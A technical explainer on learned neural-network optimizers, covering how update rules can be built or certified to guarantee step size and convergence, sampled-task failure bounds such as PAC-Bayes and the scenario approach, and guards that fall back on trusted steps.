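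Meta-training can also produce familiar techniques that nobody specified. *Meta-Learning Neural Procedural Biases* (2024) shows that a system which learns its starting weights, optimizer and loss function together can learn the equivalent of a separate learning rate for each layer. It can also learn label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, but this comes from the learned loss function rather than the optimizer.

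There seems to be no similar test of VeLO, µLO or Celo2, and no study of how learned optimizers affect memorization or safety training. For Celo2, the results for Muon are probably the best guide, since both orthogonalize their updates. But Celo2's network also takes each weight's current value as an input, which Muon uses only for weight decay, so Celo2 could have learned a drift like that of the 2020 optimizer. The experiments on Muon would not reveal it.

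In simple cases, the solution can be worked out from the form of the update, without a test. Choi and colleagues' optimizer applies the same weighting of past gradients to every weight in a group. If a and b from the earlier example are in one group, every update is a multiple of (2, 1). A run that starts at zero and reaches zero loss must then end at (2, 1), whatever the network has learned. If a and b are in separate groups, the network can move one more than the other, and the prediction for (1, −1) can again fall anywhere between −5 and 2.5.

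## Guarantees written into the update rule

In that example, the form of the update fixed where training would end, whatever the network had learned. Researchers have used the same idea to guarantee the size of a step or the convergence of a run. They restrict the form of the learned rule so that the guarantee holds for every setting of its parameters. Meta-training can still produce a bad optimizer, but not one that breaks the guarantee.

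### The length of a Celo2 step

Celo2's normalization is the simplest case. Let u be the change for a tensor of N weights just before line 7 of the algorithm. Its root mean square is

r = √((u₁² + … + u_N²) / N)

The length of u is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals r√N. Dividing by r and multiplying by the learning rate gives a step of length

η · r√N / r = η√N

The r cancels, so the size of the network's output makes no difference as long as it is finite and not zero everywhere. With η = 0.001, a matrix of a million weights moves a distance of exactly 1 per step, before weight decay. (The published code adds 10⁻⁹ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the real step very slightly shorter.)

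This limit applies to the tensor as a whole. A typical weight moves by about η, but if the network's output were zero for every other weight, a single weight could move by the full η√N, a thousand times as much in this example.

Weight decay adds a limit on the weights themselves. It multiplies them by 1 − ηα, where α is its strength. If the tensor's length is at most √N/α and ηα is at most 1, the length after the next step is at most

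(1 − ηα)√N/α + η√N = √N/α

The root-mean-square weight therefore never exceeds 1/α. The argument is the same as for Lion, but applies to a tensor instead of a single weight. Moudgil and colleagues used α = 0.1 in their language models, which gives a limit of 10. This limit is very loose, because the entries of the weight matrices in the 124-million-weight model start with a typical size of 0.02 to 0.04.

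The network still determines the direction of every step, but it can't take shorter steps near a minimum. Training converges only because the user's schedule reduces η.

Clipping shortens an update only if it exceeds a limit, so it would give a similar upper bound while still allowing small steps. But on the small language model where normalization had lowered the final loss, clipping raised it from 3.961 with no limit to 4.084. Normalization also helped only when it was used during meta-training. When Moudgil and colleagues added it to a network meta-trained without it, the loss rose slightly, to 3.992.

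### A learned term that fades

A rule that guarantees convergence has to restrict more than the length of each step. *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees* (Martin, Manchester and Furieri, 2025) does this by starting from a baseline algorithm that already converges and adding a learned term that shrinks over the run.

A single weight x is enough to show why this works. Suppose each step replaces x with

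0.5x + v

where v is the learned term. Without v, this is gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 on the loss ½x², and x halves at every step. With it, the weight after t steps is

xₜ = 0.5ᵗx₀ + Σₖ 0.5ᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ vₖ, summed over k from 0 to t − 1

If hand-written code keeps |vₖ| at or below c · 0.5ᵏ, each of the t terms in the sum is at most 2c · 0.5ᵗ, so

|xₜ| ≤ 0.5ᵗ(|x₀| + 2ct)

The halving outpaces the growth of 2ct, so x still goes to zero. With x₀ = 1 and c = 1, the baseline alone brings x to about 0.000001 in 20 steps, and even the worst possible learned term delays this by only six steps. A constant v of 0.1 is much smaller than c at the start, but it keeps x from going to zero. Instead, x approaches 0.2, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2.

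The general theorem concerns linear convergence, in which the distance to the nearest solution after t steps is at most p(t)γᵗ times the starting distance, where p is a polynomial and γ is a rate below 1. If every step of the baseline multiplies the distance by at most γ, engineers can add to each step any term whose size is at most a polynomial in t times γᵗ. The method still converges at rate γ, but with a larger polynomial factor.

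Other baselines, such as Nesterov's accelerated method (a form of gradient descent with momentum), can move away from the solution before they converge, and could amplify the learned term in the meantime. With these baselines, the learned term is allowed to act only once every N steps, where N is large enough that N baseline steps are certain to reduce the distance to the solution. The guaranteed rate worsens from γ to γ · p(N)^(1/N). If γ = 0.9 and p is always 2, N must be at least 7, which gives a rate of 0.994. With N = 50, the rate is 0.913.

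Martin and colleagues prove that this restriction excludes very few of the best optimizers. If an algorithm converges at rate γ, its next point and the baseline's next point from the same position both approach the solutions at that rate. The difference between them, v, therefore also shrinks at rate γ, and adding v to the baseline's next point reproduces the algorithm exactly.

The proof requires a baseline that gets closer to a solution at every step and responds smoothly enough to changes in its input. The other algorithm must be "regular", meaning that its steps also shrink at rate γ. This rules out, for example, an algorithm that jumps forever between two equally good solutions. The result shows that a suitable v exists, but meta-training may not find it, and a particular network may be unable to represent it.

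In their experiments, Martin and colleagues use the form

vₜ = q(t) · γᵗ · tanh(LSTM output)

where q is a polynomial with trained coefficients. The LSTM takes in the losses, gradients and positions so far. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the limit holds for any finite output, and the guarantee passes the replacement test for the LSTM. The trusted part consists of the baseline, the code that applies the limit, and the assumption that the baseline really does converge at rate γ on the problem at hand.

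### Problems the theorem covers

| Baseline | Problems | Restriction on the learned term |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Smooth losses that satisfy the restricted secant inequality | Must fade |
| Nesterov's method | Smooth, strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature) | Must fade, and acts only every N steps |
| Proximal point method | Some convex losses, including ones with sharp corners | Must fade |
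| Projected gradient descent | Smooth, strongly convex losses with linear constraints | Must fade and keep the point within the constraints |

The restricted secant inequality is the least demanding of these conditions on a smooth loss. If x* is the minimum nearest to x, it requires

∇F(x) · (x − x*) ≥ (μ/2) · ‖x − x*‖²

for some positive μ. Moving against the gradient must therefore lead toward the nearest minimum from every point, and more strongly from further away. Some nonconvex losses satisfy this, but none that has a flat point other than a minimum.

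Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed rate can be very slow. For gradient descent it is γ = √(1 − μ²/β²), where β limits how fast the gradient can change. If μ is a hundredth of β, the guarantee allows about 14,000 steps to halve the distance. The learned term is meant to make convergence much faster than this on typical problems.

Martin and colleagues tested the method on systems of linear equations that are hard to solve accurately, with Nesterov's method as the baseline. They meta-trained on 1,024 random variants of one system, in runs of 10,000 steps. On 256 new variants, the learned optimizer made faster early progress than the baseline by first taking steps that raised the loss but built up momentum sooner. A guard that rejected any increase in the loss would have blocked these steps.

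The guarantee made meta-training easier in this case. Without the limit that makes the learned term fade, meta-training became so unstable that the runs had to be shortened to 30 steps, and the resulting optimizers could diverge when run for longer, even on problems from the same distribution.

Their other test used a controller that repeatedly plans 20 moves ahead, with a limit on the size of each move. When it had time for only a few optimization steps per plan, the learned optimizer produced lower costs than projected gradient descent. It had learned to go straight to the limit when the best plan required moves of that size. Neither experiment trained a neural network.

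### Penalizing the worst case during meta-training

In *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025) allow settings with no guarantee during meta-training but penalize them. They learn a step size and a momentum value for each of K steps, plus a few fixed settings for some algorithms. The update rule contains no neural network.

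The worst case is easy to calculate for the loss ½hx², where the curvature h is unknown but lies between 1 and 3. A step of size a multiplies the error by 1 − ah. The best constant step size is 0.5, which leaves at most a quarter of the error after two steps. Step sizes of 0.773 and then 0.369 leave at most a seventh, even though the first step can increase the error by up to 32%. A certificate for the whole sequence can allow that first step, which a rule requiring progress at every step would exclude.

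For more general convex functions, Sambharya and colleagues use a technique from 2014 called performance estimation. It looks for the function in a given class on which the algorithm does worst. There are infinitely many candidates, but only their values and gradients at the solution and the points the algorithm visits affect the result. The computer can therefore search over those numbers, subject to inequalities that any function in the class must satisfy. This is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that standard software can solve. Its size grows with the number of steps but not with the number of variables. For gradient descent on convex functions, the answer is a number W such that

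final loss − lowest possible loss ≤ W · (starting distance from the solution)²

for every function in the class. Meta-training then minimizes

average loss on the training problems + λ · max(0, W − target)²

The penalty applies only when W is above the target, and it doesn't guarantee that W will reach the target. In one test with a target of 0.2, W ended at 0.219. Sambharya and colleagues therefore solve the program once more after meta-training to find the exact value of W for the final settings.

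The certificate covers only those settings, whereas Martin and colleagues' guarantee covers every setting of the LSTM. But the certificate still doesn't require trust in meta-training, because the last calculation is valid however the settings were found. The certificate does depend on the solver being accurate and the new problem belonging to the class.

That test used logistic regression, a convex problem with 785 variables, to tell two handwritten digits apart. Meta-training used only ten problems.

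| Method | Certified W (lower is stronger) | Average steps to come within 0.0001 of the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov's method | 0.011 | 484 |
| Learned, target 0.2 | 0.219 | 101 |
| Learned, target 0.8 | 0.772 | 39 |
| Learned, no penalty | None | 31 |

The learned methods are faster than the hand-written one on typical problems but have weaker certificates. The certificates assume a limit on how quickly the gradient changes, which Sambharya and colleagues set to the largest value among the training problems. A new dataset could exceed that limit, but for logistic regression the user can check this from the data before training starts.

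The penalty helped on sparse coding, which reconstructs a signal from a small number of components. On signals with triple the original variance, the versions without a penalty diverged, with final errors at least 100 million times the starting error. After 30 steps, the version with the penalty had one-sixth the error of Nesterov's method. A bound on average performance over sampled problems would not have covered this change of distribution.

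### Whether neural networks meet the assumptions

Training a neural network is much harder to analyse than any of these problems. *Deep FlexQP* (2025), a paper on learned solvers for constrained problems, mentions worst-case certificates of this kind but describes formal performance guarantees for learned optimizers as an open challenge. The main objection to such guarantees is that deep networks rarely satisfy the assumptions in the proofs.

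The restricted secant inequality fails even for a small network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Suppose every weight is zero except the output bias, which is set to the best constant prediction. Changing only the hidden weights has no effect because the output weights are zero, and changing only the output weights has no effect because the hidden units all output zero. The gradient is therefore zero, even though the network ignores its input and better weights almost certainly exist.

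Training might still avoid such points, so it makes sense to measure what happens along the way. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, computed the ratio

Σ ∇F(wₜ) · (wₜ − w*) / Σ (F(wₜ) − F(w*))

where w* is the final set of weights from an earlier run. For a convex loss the ratio is at least 1. If it is lower but still positive, many convergence proofs survive with a looser bound, so a ratio of 0.1 makes the bound ten times worse. A negative ratio defeats them.

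On CIFAR-10 images, the ratio indicated convex behaviour with AdamW and stayed above 0.5 for gradient descent with momentum. For the language model BERT, it was below 1 but above 0.1 with both optimizers. For GPT-2 it was negative with both, and ImageNet showed a similar lack of convexity. Since people routinely train such models successfully, proofs based on convexity can't explain why training works.

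But a negative ratio is not conclusive, because a network can have many equally good sets of weights and the new run may have been heading for a different one. *Gradient Descent Is Optimal Under Lower Restricted Secant Inequality* (2022) describes a test that reduces this problem. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, saved the final weights, and repeated the run with the same random seed. For several optimizers, the gradients during the repeated run were compatible with the restricted secant inequality relative to the saved weights.

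This is the condition that Martin and colleagues need for gradient descent, so their theorem may describe some real training runs fairly well. But the test is weak support for a guarantee, because it checked only one path on an easy task, and the theorem requires the inequality at every point the learned term might reach. An engineer would also need to know μ and β before training to set the learning rate and how fast the learned term fades.

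Some proofs also make assumptions about the optimizer's learned parameters. The convergence proof for LISTA-CPSS, a learned method for sparse problems, requires the learned matrices and the intermediate solutions to satisfy certain conditions. In *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent*, Song, Lin and Xu (2025) found that the method often violated these conditions after meta-training, especially in the early steps. Code that enforces a condition, such as the tanh in Martin and colleagues' rule, avoids this problem.

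### Smooth losses with many valleys

Some guarantees require only that the loss be smooth, and it may have any number of local minima. A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved.

Song and colleagues' design gives a simple example. A network chooses a separate step size dᵢ for each variable, and a sigmoid function keeps it between 0 and 2/β. They prove convergence only for quadratic problems, but for any β-smooth loss with exact gradients gᵢ, the standard inequality gives

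new loss ≤ old loss − Σ dᵢ(1 − βdᵢ/2)gᵢ²

No term in the sum can be negative, so the loss never rises, whatever the network has learned. But the loss might not fall by much, because the network could output step sizes close to zero.

Martin and Furieri (2024), in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, rule out this kind of stalling by keeping a full gradient step. Their update is

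wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇f(wₜ) + vₜ

with η below 1/β. The learned term v can be anything whose squared lengths have a finite sum over an endless run. A term that shrinks like 1/t qualifies, though it fades far more slowly than 0.5ᵗ. With η = 1/(2β), their proof gives

‖∇f(wₜ)‖² / (8β) ≤ f(wₜ) − f(wₜ₊₁) + 3β‖vₜ‖²

Adding this up over all steps leaves a finite total on the right, because the loss has a lowest value. The squared gradients therefore also have a finite sum, so the gradient goes to zero. As in the later work, Martin and Furieri show that every algorithm with this kind of convergence can be written in this form.

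A zero gradient is a much weaker result than a good model. The run could end in a poor valley, or at a point like the network that ignores its input. The theorem also says nothing about how soon the gradient becomes small. A learned term that does arbitrary damage for 100,000 steps and then stops satisfies the condition, so a run of that length has no protection. Fixing a limit V on the sum of the squared lengths of v solves this. The inequality then implies that the average squared gradient over T steps is at most

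(8β · (starting loss − lowest loss) + 24β²V) / T

These results use exact gradients. A separate theorem allows batches, but it assumes that training goes through them in a fixed order, rather than drawing them at random, and that the step sizes are steadily controlled.

Martin and Furieri tested the batch version on a single-layer classifier for handwritten digits. After 20 steps, the classifier reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 79.7% using the best hand-designed method. When they replaced the classifier's tanh function with ReLU, which meta-training had not included, the accuracies were 86.3% and 61.1%. An unrestricted LSTM optimizer reached similar accuracies, but its updates did not fade and the classifier's weights eventually diverged. The weights did not diverge in any run with the restricted optimizer.

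The ReLU result is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it, because a ReLU's gradient jumps at zero and the loss is therefore not smooth. Deep networks can violate the smoothness assumption even with smooth activation functions. For example, the loss (ab − 1)², which has one weight in each of two layers, has curvature 2b² with respect to a. This is 200 when b = 10 and 20,000 when b = 100, so no single β bounds the curvature everywhere. Keeping the weights in a bounded set would give a finite β, but for a large network β would probably be so high that the permitted learning rate would be too small to use.

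The best-performing learned optimizers do not have the form these guarantees require. The learned part of STAR does not fade, and Celo2 has no convergent baseline for the weights its network updates.

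## Guarantees estimated from sampled tasks

Even when an optimizer has no guarantee built into its form, engineers can still run it on many sampled tasks, count the failures, and calculate an upper limit on how often it will fail on new tasks of the same kind. The calculation uses only the test results, so the loss need not be smooth or convex, and nobody has to understand the update rule. But the limit applies to the failure rate across tasks and doesn't guarantee that any particular run will succeed.

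### No failures in 300 tasks

The engineers first need a definition of failure that a program can check, such as a loss that is still above 0.5 after 10,000 steps. Suppose the optimizer then passes on all 300 sampled tasks. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This is 4.9% for p = 1% and only 0.2% for p = 2%, so an optimizer with a failure rate much above 1% would probably have failed at least once. In general, N tasks without a failure give the bound

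p ≤ 1 − β^(1/N)

with confidence 1 − β. For N = 300 and β = 0.05, the bound is 0.99%. The 95% confidence describes the test rather than the optimizer: whatever the true failure rate is, there is at most a 5% chance that the test produces a bound below it.

At this confidence level, the bound is close to 3/N when no sampled task fails, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million tasks. The test still gives a useful bound when a few tasks fail. With three failures in 300 tasks, the upper bound is about 2.6%.

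### What has to hold

The tasks must be independent draws. Suppose the 300 tasks come from ten datasets, each with 30 different sets of starting weights. If the optimizer always succeeds or fails on a whole dataset at once, the engineers have only ten independent draws, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%.

New tasks must also come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The failure rate depends on both the optimizer and the distribution, so the same optimizer can have a failure rate of 0.1% on small image classifiers and 40% on language models.

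Finally, the engineers must settle on the optimizer and its tuning procedure before the test. Celo2's users typically try several learning rates and keep the best, so a test of Celo2 should repeat that search on every task. The bound is invalid if the engineers use the test tasks to choose between optimizers. If 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 1% and fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them passes all 300 tasks. Dividing β by 20 corrects for this and raises the bound to 2.0%.

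That correction works for a short list of candidates, but meta-training chooses from infinitely many parameter settings. The simplest solution is to finish meta-training, freeze the optimizer and test it on fresh tasks. PAC-Bayes bounds let engineers use the same tasks for both meta-training and testing.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Sucker and Ochs (2022) describe the framework in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms* as the first for learning optimizers with guarantees of this kind. The bound covers a probability distribution over optimizers rather than a single optimizer. Engineers choose a prior distribution, P₀, without using the sampled tasks. Meta-training then produces a posterior distribution, P, which might be a bell curve around each trained parameter. To use the optimizer, engineers draw its parameters at random from P.

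Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, use the form

kl(R̂ ‖ R) ≤ (KL(P ‖ P₀) + log(N/δ)) / N

which holds with confidence at least 1 − δ. R̂ is the failure rate on the N sampled tasks and R is the true failure rate, both averaged over P. The term KL(P ‖ P₀) measures how far meta-training has moved the distribution away from the prior. The left side measures the gap between the two failure rates:

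kl(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

When there are no failures, it simplifies to −log(1 − R). For the earlier example of 300 tasks and 95% confidence, this gives the following bounds.

| KL(P ‖ P₀) | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 300 | 64% |

The inequality holds for every posterior at once, so engineers can choose P after seeing how each candidate performed. This freedom makes the bound looser, and more so the further P is from the prior, so a good prior helps keep the bound tight. Sucker, Fadili and Ochs (2024), in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, build their prior from a separate set of tasks so that P ends up closer to it after the final stage of learning.

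### Bounds compared with measured results

Sambharya and Stellato included the bound in the meta-training objective. In one experiment, each task was to learn a sine curve from five points with a small neural network. Meta-training learned the network's starting weights, and ordinary gradient descent trained the network from there. A run counted as a success if, after ten steps, the network's predictions were within 1 of the true values at all 100 test points.

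With 50,000 sampled tasks, the guaranteed success rate was at least 87%. On 1,000 new tasks, the measured success rate was between 90% and 95%. A network with ordinary pretraining succeeded only about a third of the time, so the guarantee was strong enough to show that meta-learning helped.

They also tested optimizers with learned steps on sparse coding. The errors below are in decibels, where a drop of 10 means a tenfold smaller squared error, and 0 is no better than answering zero everywhere. The error stays below the given figure on 90% of tasks.

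| Method | Trained parameters | Measured | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLISTA | 50 | −41.0 | −39 |
| ALISTA | 20 | −29.5 | −25 |
| TiLISTA | About 131,000 | −30.3 | −28 |
| LISTA | About 3.9 million | −1.3 | 0 |

Sambharya and Stellato attribute LISTA's poor result to its very large number of parameters, which makes the penalty for moving away from the prior large and hard to reduce. But the number of parameters is not the only factor, since TiLISTA has more parameters than ALISTA and its guarantee is still closer to its measured result than ALISTA's is. This is probably because TiLISTA's prior was centred on a precomputed matrix, so meta-training had less to change.

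Celo2's network has only a few hundred parameters, so the compute needed for the runs would be a greater obstacle than the network's size. In the sine experiment, the published procedure runs 20,000 random draws of the parameters on every sampled task. With 50,000 tasks, that is a billion runs, which is feasible when each run takes ten steps but not when each run trains a language model.

A valid bound can also be much weaker than the optimizer's actual performance. Sucker and colleagues trained small neural networks with a learned optimizer that reached a target loss in about 25 steps, while a tuned Adam had not reached it after 200. Their bound guaranteed only that the learned optimizer would do roughly as well as Adam on average. It also covered only the loss after a set number of steps, so it did not rule out divergence later.

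### Estimating the chance of convergence

Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, tried to extend the method to convergence. They started from an existing theorem, which covers a broad class of losses and requires three things of a training run:

- Every step reduces the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the squared step length.
- The gradient after each step is no longer than a fixed multiple of the step.
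- The weights stay within some bounded region.

If a run meets these conditions forever, it converges to a point where the gradient is zero, or to the equivalent for losses with sharp corners. The researchers counted how often runs met the conditions and used a PAC-Bayes bound to extend the result to new tasks. For networks with 351 weights, each fitted to 50 noisy data points, they report guaranteed convergence on about 92% of tasks.

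The weakness is that nobody can observe an endless run. Meta-training in this experiment used 250 steps. Any finite run in which the loss falls at every step meets all three conditions, however it would have continued, because suitable multiples always exist and the weights are always bounded. The 92% therefore applies only to the observed steps, as the researchers acknowledge, and would not reveal an optimizer that diverges later. The first condition is also a poor fit for training on random batches, where the loss often rises for a step or two.

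### The scenario approach

The scenario approach lets engineers choose a threshold from the data and still use the simple formula for zero failures. Huang, Goulart and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Parametric Optimization Problems*, apply it to the number of steps a solver needs. They run the solver on N sampled problems, record how many steps each one takes, and use the largest number as the limit. With confidence 1 − β, the share of new problems that need more steps is at most

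ε = 1 − β^(1/N)

To see why, suppose exactly a fraction ε of all problems need more than T steps. The slowest of the N sampled problems needs at most T steps only if all N do, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 random starting states of a small control problem. The slowest run took 8,200 steps. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.92% of new starting states need more steps than that. Engineers who cannot wait that long can choose a lower limit that some of the sampled runs exceed, but the bound on the failure rate is then higher. In the experiment, these bounds were close to the measured failure rates.

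The solver, OSQP, is hand-written, but the proof uses only the recorded step counts, so it would also apply to a learned optimizer fixed in advance. The proof also extends to fitting more than one number when the fitting problem is convex. In the example with 300 tasks, fitting two numbers would raise the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%. Meta-training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem can certify a step limit chosen from the data, but not the choice of the network's parameters.

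### A much larger model, trained once

These methods are weakest in the case that matters most for learned optimizers, which is training a model unlike those tested. Suppose engineers test an optimizer on 300 models with up to a million weights, then use it to train one with a billion. The large model does not come from the tested distribution, so the 1% bound would still be correct even if the optimizer failed on every model of that size. The same applies to a new architecture, and learned optimizers have failed after both kinds of change.

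If the distribution of tasks changes moderately, so that no kind of task becomes more than ten times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, for example from 1% to 10%. This limit doesn't apply to tasks that could not have appeared in the test.

Adding a few large models to the sample helps very little. If they make up 0.5% of the distribution, there is a 22% chance that 300 draws include none of them. Even if some appear, the optimizer could fail on every large model and still have an overall failure rate below 1%. Ochs and Sucker (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms*, give an example in which 99% of problems have the same curvature and 1% have a much higher one. A step size that solves the common problems in one step multiplies the error by 99 at every step on a problem with 100 times the curvature. They consider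 it reasonable to accept rare failures in exchange for speed. That holds if all the problems are equally important, but not if the rare one is the company's largest training run.

Sampling only large models would solve the problem in principle, but 300 full-size test runs would cost far more than the one run they were meant to protect. A large run may also happen only once, so even if engineers could establish a 1% failure rate for such runs, no later successes would make up for a failure.

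### Repeated, similar problems

Many optimizers do solve similar problems repeatedly. A drone's controller may solve a new optimization problem many times a second, and a scanner reconstructs thousands of images from the same kind of measurement. Engineers can collect a large sample of real problems, and the next problem will closely resemble them.

In these settings, sampled guarantees can be far more useful than worst-case ones. Sambharya and Stellato tested a hand-written solver on 1,000 problems from simulated drone flights. It reached the required accuracy within 1,367 steps on 90% of problems. The sampled guarantee for 90% of problems was 1,509 steps, while they estimated the worst-case guarantee at about 83 million steps.

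Consecutive problems in one flight are closely related, so they are not independent samples. Sambharya and Stellato therefore drew problems at random from a pool of many flights, and their guarantee applies to a random problem from that pool. A flight in their simulations has about 100 problems, so the 90% figure allows an average of about ten slow ones per flight. To get a guarantee for whole flights, an engineer would have to sample flights and count each one as a failure if any of its problems was too slow.

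Some neural network training also fits this pattern. A company that fine-tunes the same base model for thousands of customers could freeze a learned optimizer, test it on the datasets of 300 randomly chosen customers, and bound its failure rate for the rest. The company would need a new test if it switched to a larger base model or started serving a different kind of customer. Audits of a finished model's predictions use the same arithmetic, but they sample inputs instead of tasks.

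## Guards that reject a proposed update

A guard tests each update that the learned optimizer proposes during a run. When an update fails the test, the guard applies a trusted update instead or restores an earlier state. Knowing that an optimizer fails on at most 1% of tasks gives a company no such protection in a run that turns out to be one of the failures. The strength of a guard's guarantee depends mainly on how accurate the test is and what happens after a rejection.

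### Testing a proposal with a trusted step

Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, judge a proposal by how far a trusted method would move from it. Let T(x) be the point that the trusted method reaches from x in one step. For gradient descent with learning rate η,

T(x) = x − η∇f(x)

so the length of the trusted step, ‖x − T(x)‖, is η times the length of the gradient. On a convex problem it is zero only at a solution. The guard also keeps a reference value R, taken from the lengths of earlier trusted steps. Each round then works as follows:

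1. The learned optimizer proposes a point y.
2. The guard computes ‖y − T(y)‖.
3. If this is at most αR, where α is a constant below 1, the run moves to y and the guard lowers R.
4. Otherwise the run moves from its current point x to T(x).

Take the loss ½x² with η = 0.5, so that a trusted step halves x. Suppose x = 2, R = 1 and α = 0.9. A proposal of 5 fails because the trusted step from there has length 2.5, which exceeds the limit αR = 0.9. The run instead takes the trusted step from 2 to 1. If the next proposal is 1.5, the trusted step from there has length 0.75, so the proposal passes even though it raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.125. Heaton and colleagues allow such increases because learned optimizers sometimes get worse for a few steps before reaching a better result. They therefore require progress on average rather than at every step.

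The theorem applies to convex problems that have a solution. At each step, the trusted method must bring the run closer to every solution, unless the run has already reached one. The length of its steps must also grow without bound as the run gets farther from the origin. Under these conditions, the distance between the run and the set of solutions goes to zero.

The proof has two cases. If only finitely many proposals pass, the run eventually takes only trusted steps, which converge by a classical theorem. If infinitely many pass, R goes to zero, so the accepted points approach the set of solutions. The trusted steps in between don't undo this progress, because they never increase the distance to a solution.

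In the version published in 2023, Heaton and colleagues added the length of the proposed move to the test:

‖y − T(y)‖ + c‖y − x‖ ≤ αR

Here c is a positive constant, and R shrinks by at least a fixed factor after every accepted proposal. An accepted move can't be longer than αR/c, so the total length of the accepted moves is finite. This stops the run from moving forever among equally good solutions, and the newer theorem shows that it converges to a single one. The experiments, however, used c = 0, for which only the weaker conclusion holds.

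The guarantee passes the replacement test because neither proof uses any property of the learned optimizer. It also covers the "not a number" values that would break Celo2's bound on the step, provided the code accepts a proposal only when the test is true. In standard computer arithmetic, any comparison with such a value is false, so this code will reject the proposal. Code that rejects a proposal only when the length exceeds the limit would accept it.

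One experiment trained ALISTA, a learned method for sparse coding, on signals with about 10% nonzero entries. On new signals of the same kind, the guard never rejected a proposal, and the learned methods in the study needed at most about a tenth of the computation of hand-written methods. On signals with twice as many nonzero entries and larger values, ALISTA diverged without the guard. With the guard, it converged, using the fallback only at steps 2, 7 and 12. In another test, an optimizer trained to remove one kind of noise from images was applied to a different kind, and the guard intermittently rejected its updates from the third step on.

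These learned methods have settings for a fixed number of steps, then continue with the fallback alone. *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (Sambharya and Stellato, 2024) relies entirely on this kind of switch. Its method uses learned step sizes for a set number of steps, then a constant setting that is known to converge on convex problems. The method doesn't test its updates, so it avoids measurement errors, but nothing protects the run before the switch. If the learned phase multiplied the distance to the solution by 1,000 and the final phase reduced it by 1% per step, the run would need almost 700 steps to get back to where it started.

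### Comparing two losses

Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, use a simpler test. From the current weights x, the learned optimizer proposes y and gradient descent proposes

z = x − η∇F(x)

where F is the loss. The run moves to y if F(y) < F(z), and to z otherwise.

If the loss is β-smooth and η is below 2/β, the gradient step satisfies

F(z) ≤ F(x) − η(1 − βη/2) · ‖∇F(x)‖²

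The chosen point is never worse than z, so it satisfies the same inequality. The fallback supplies all of the guaranteed decrease, and the learned optimizer can only add to it.

The theorem also requires strong convexity, with a minimum curvature μ. The squared gradient is then at least 2μ times the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. With η = 1/β, each step multiplies this gap by at most 1 − μ/β. If μ is a hundredth of β, the gap halves at least every 69 steps. (The published proof divides by μ at one point where it should multiply. This gives a wrong rate and an unnecessary limit on the learning rate, but the run still converges.)

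In a footnote, Vítků and colleagues state that without convexity the run converges to a local minimum. The inequality implies only that the gradient goes to zero, which can also happen at a flat point that is not a minimum.

A second version of the theorem allows noisy gradients, provided they are correct on average, their variance is bounded, and the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t. But the guard must still compare exact losses, computed over the whole dataset. In practice this would be far too slow, so the researchers compare estimates instead:

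1. Make two copies of the current weights.
2. Run the learned optimizer on one copy and gradient descent on the other for ten steps, using the same ten batches.
3. Compute the average loss of each copy on ten fresh batches.
4. Keep the copy with the lower average and discard the other.

The ten steps give the learned optimizer time to recover from an early rise in the loss. Vítků and colleagues found that it needed this time to work. However, each step requires two gradients instead of one, plus two extra evaluations of the loss.

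### Results with the loss guard

The main experiments used an LSTM optimizer of the 2016 design, meta-trained in runs of 100 steps on a digit classifier with 20 hidden units. On the same classifier, the unguarded optimizer was faster than the alternatives at first but began to diverge after about 1,000 steps. The guarded run kept the fast start, then relied increasingly on gradient descent and continued to improve.

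When the target model was a convolutional network, the learned optimizer diverged almost immediately, and the guarded run closely followed plain gradient descent. The guard therefore prevented divergence, but the learned optimizer added computation without improving the result. The guarded run did better on a small classification task in which the points lie on two spirals. Gradient descent got stuck, while the guarded run escaped and, after 50,000 steps, was well ahead of both gradient descent and the learned optimizer alone.

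Vítků and colleagues also tested the guard based on trusted steps. It prevented divergence on the digit classifier, but training lost much of its early speed. The guard failed on the convolutional networks, and in one case the loss overflowed. They searched for better settings but found none. The theorem assumes a convex problem and exact gradients, so these failures don't contradict it.

A guard needs a stable fallback. In early trials, the learning rate for gradient descent was too high, and the loss exploded as soon as the guard switched to it. Using Adam as the fallback gave considerably better results on the spirals, but the proof requires a fallback that lowers the loss at every step, or at least on average, and Adam doesn't guarantee that. The theorem for noisy gradients doesn't cover the gradient descent runs either, because their learning rate shrank roughly in proportion to t to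 the power −1.5, faster than the theorem assumes. The steps could in principle become too small for the run to reach the minimum.

### The effect of measurement noise

On another small task, with points arranged in circles, the guarded run itself began to diverge after about 20,000 steps. Vítků and colleagues suspected that ten batches were too few to tell which copy was better. Near a minimum, the two copies have almost the same loss, but the loss estimates still vary from one set of batches to the next.

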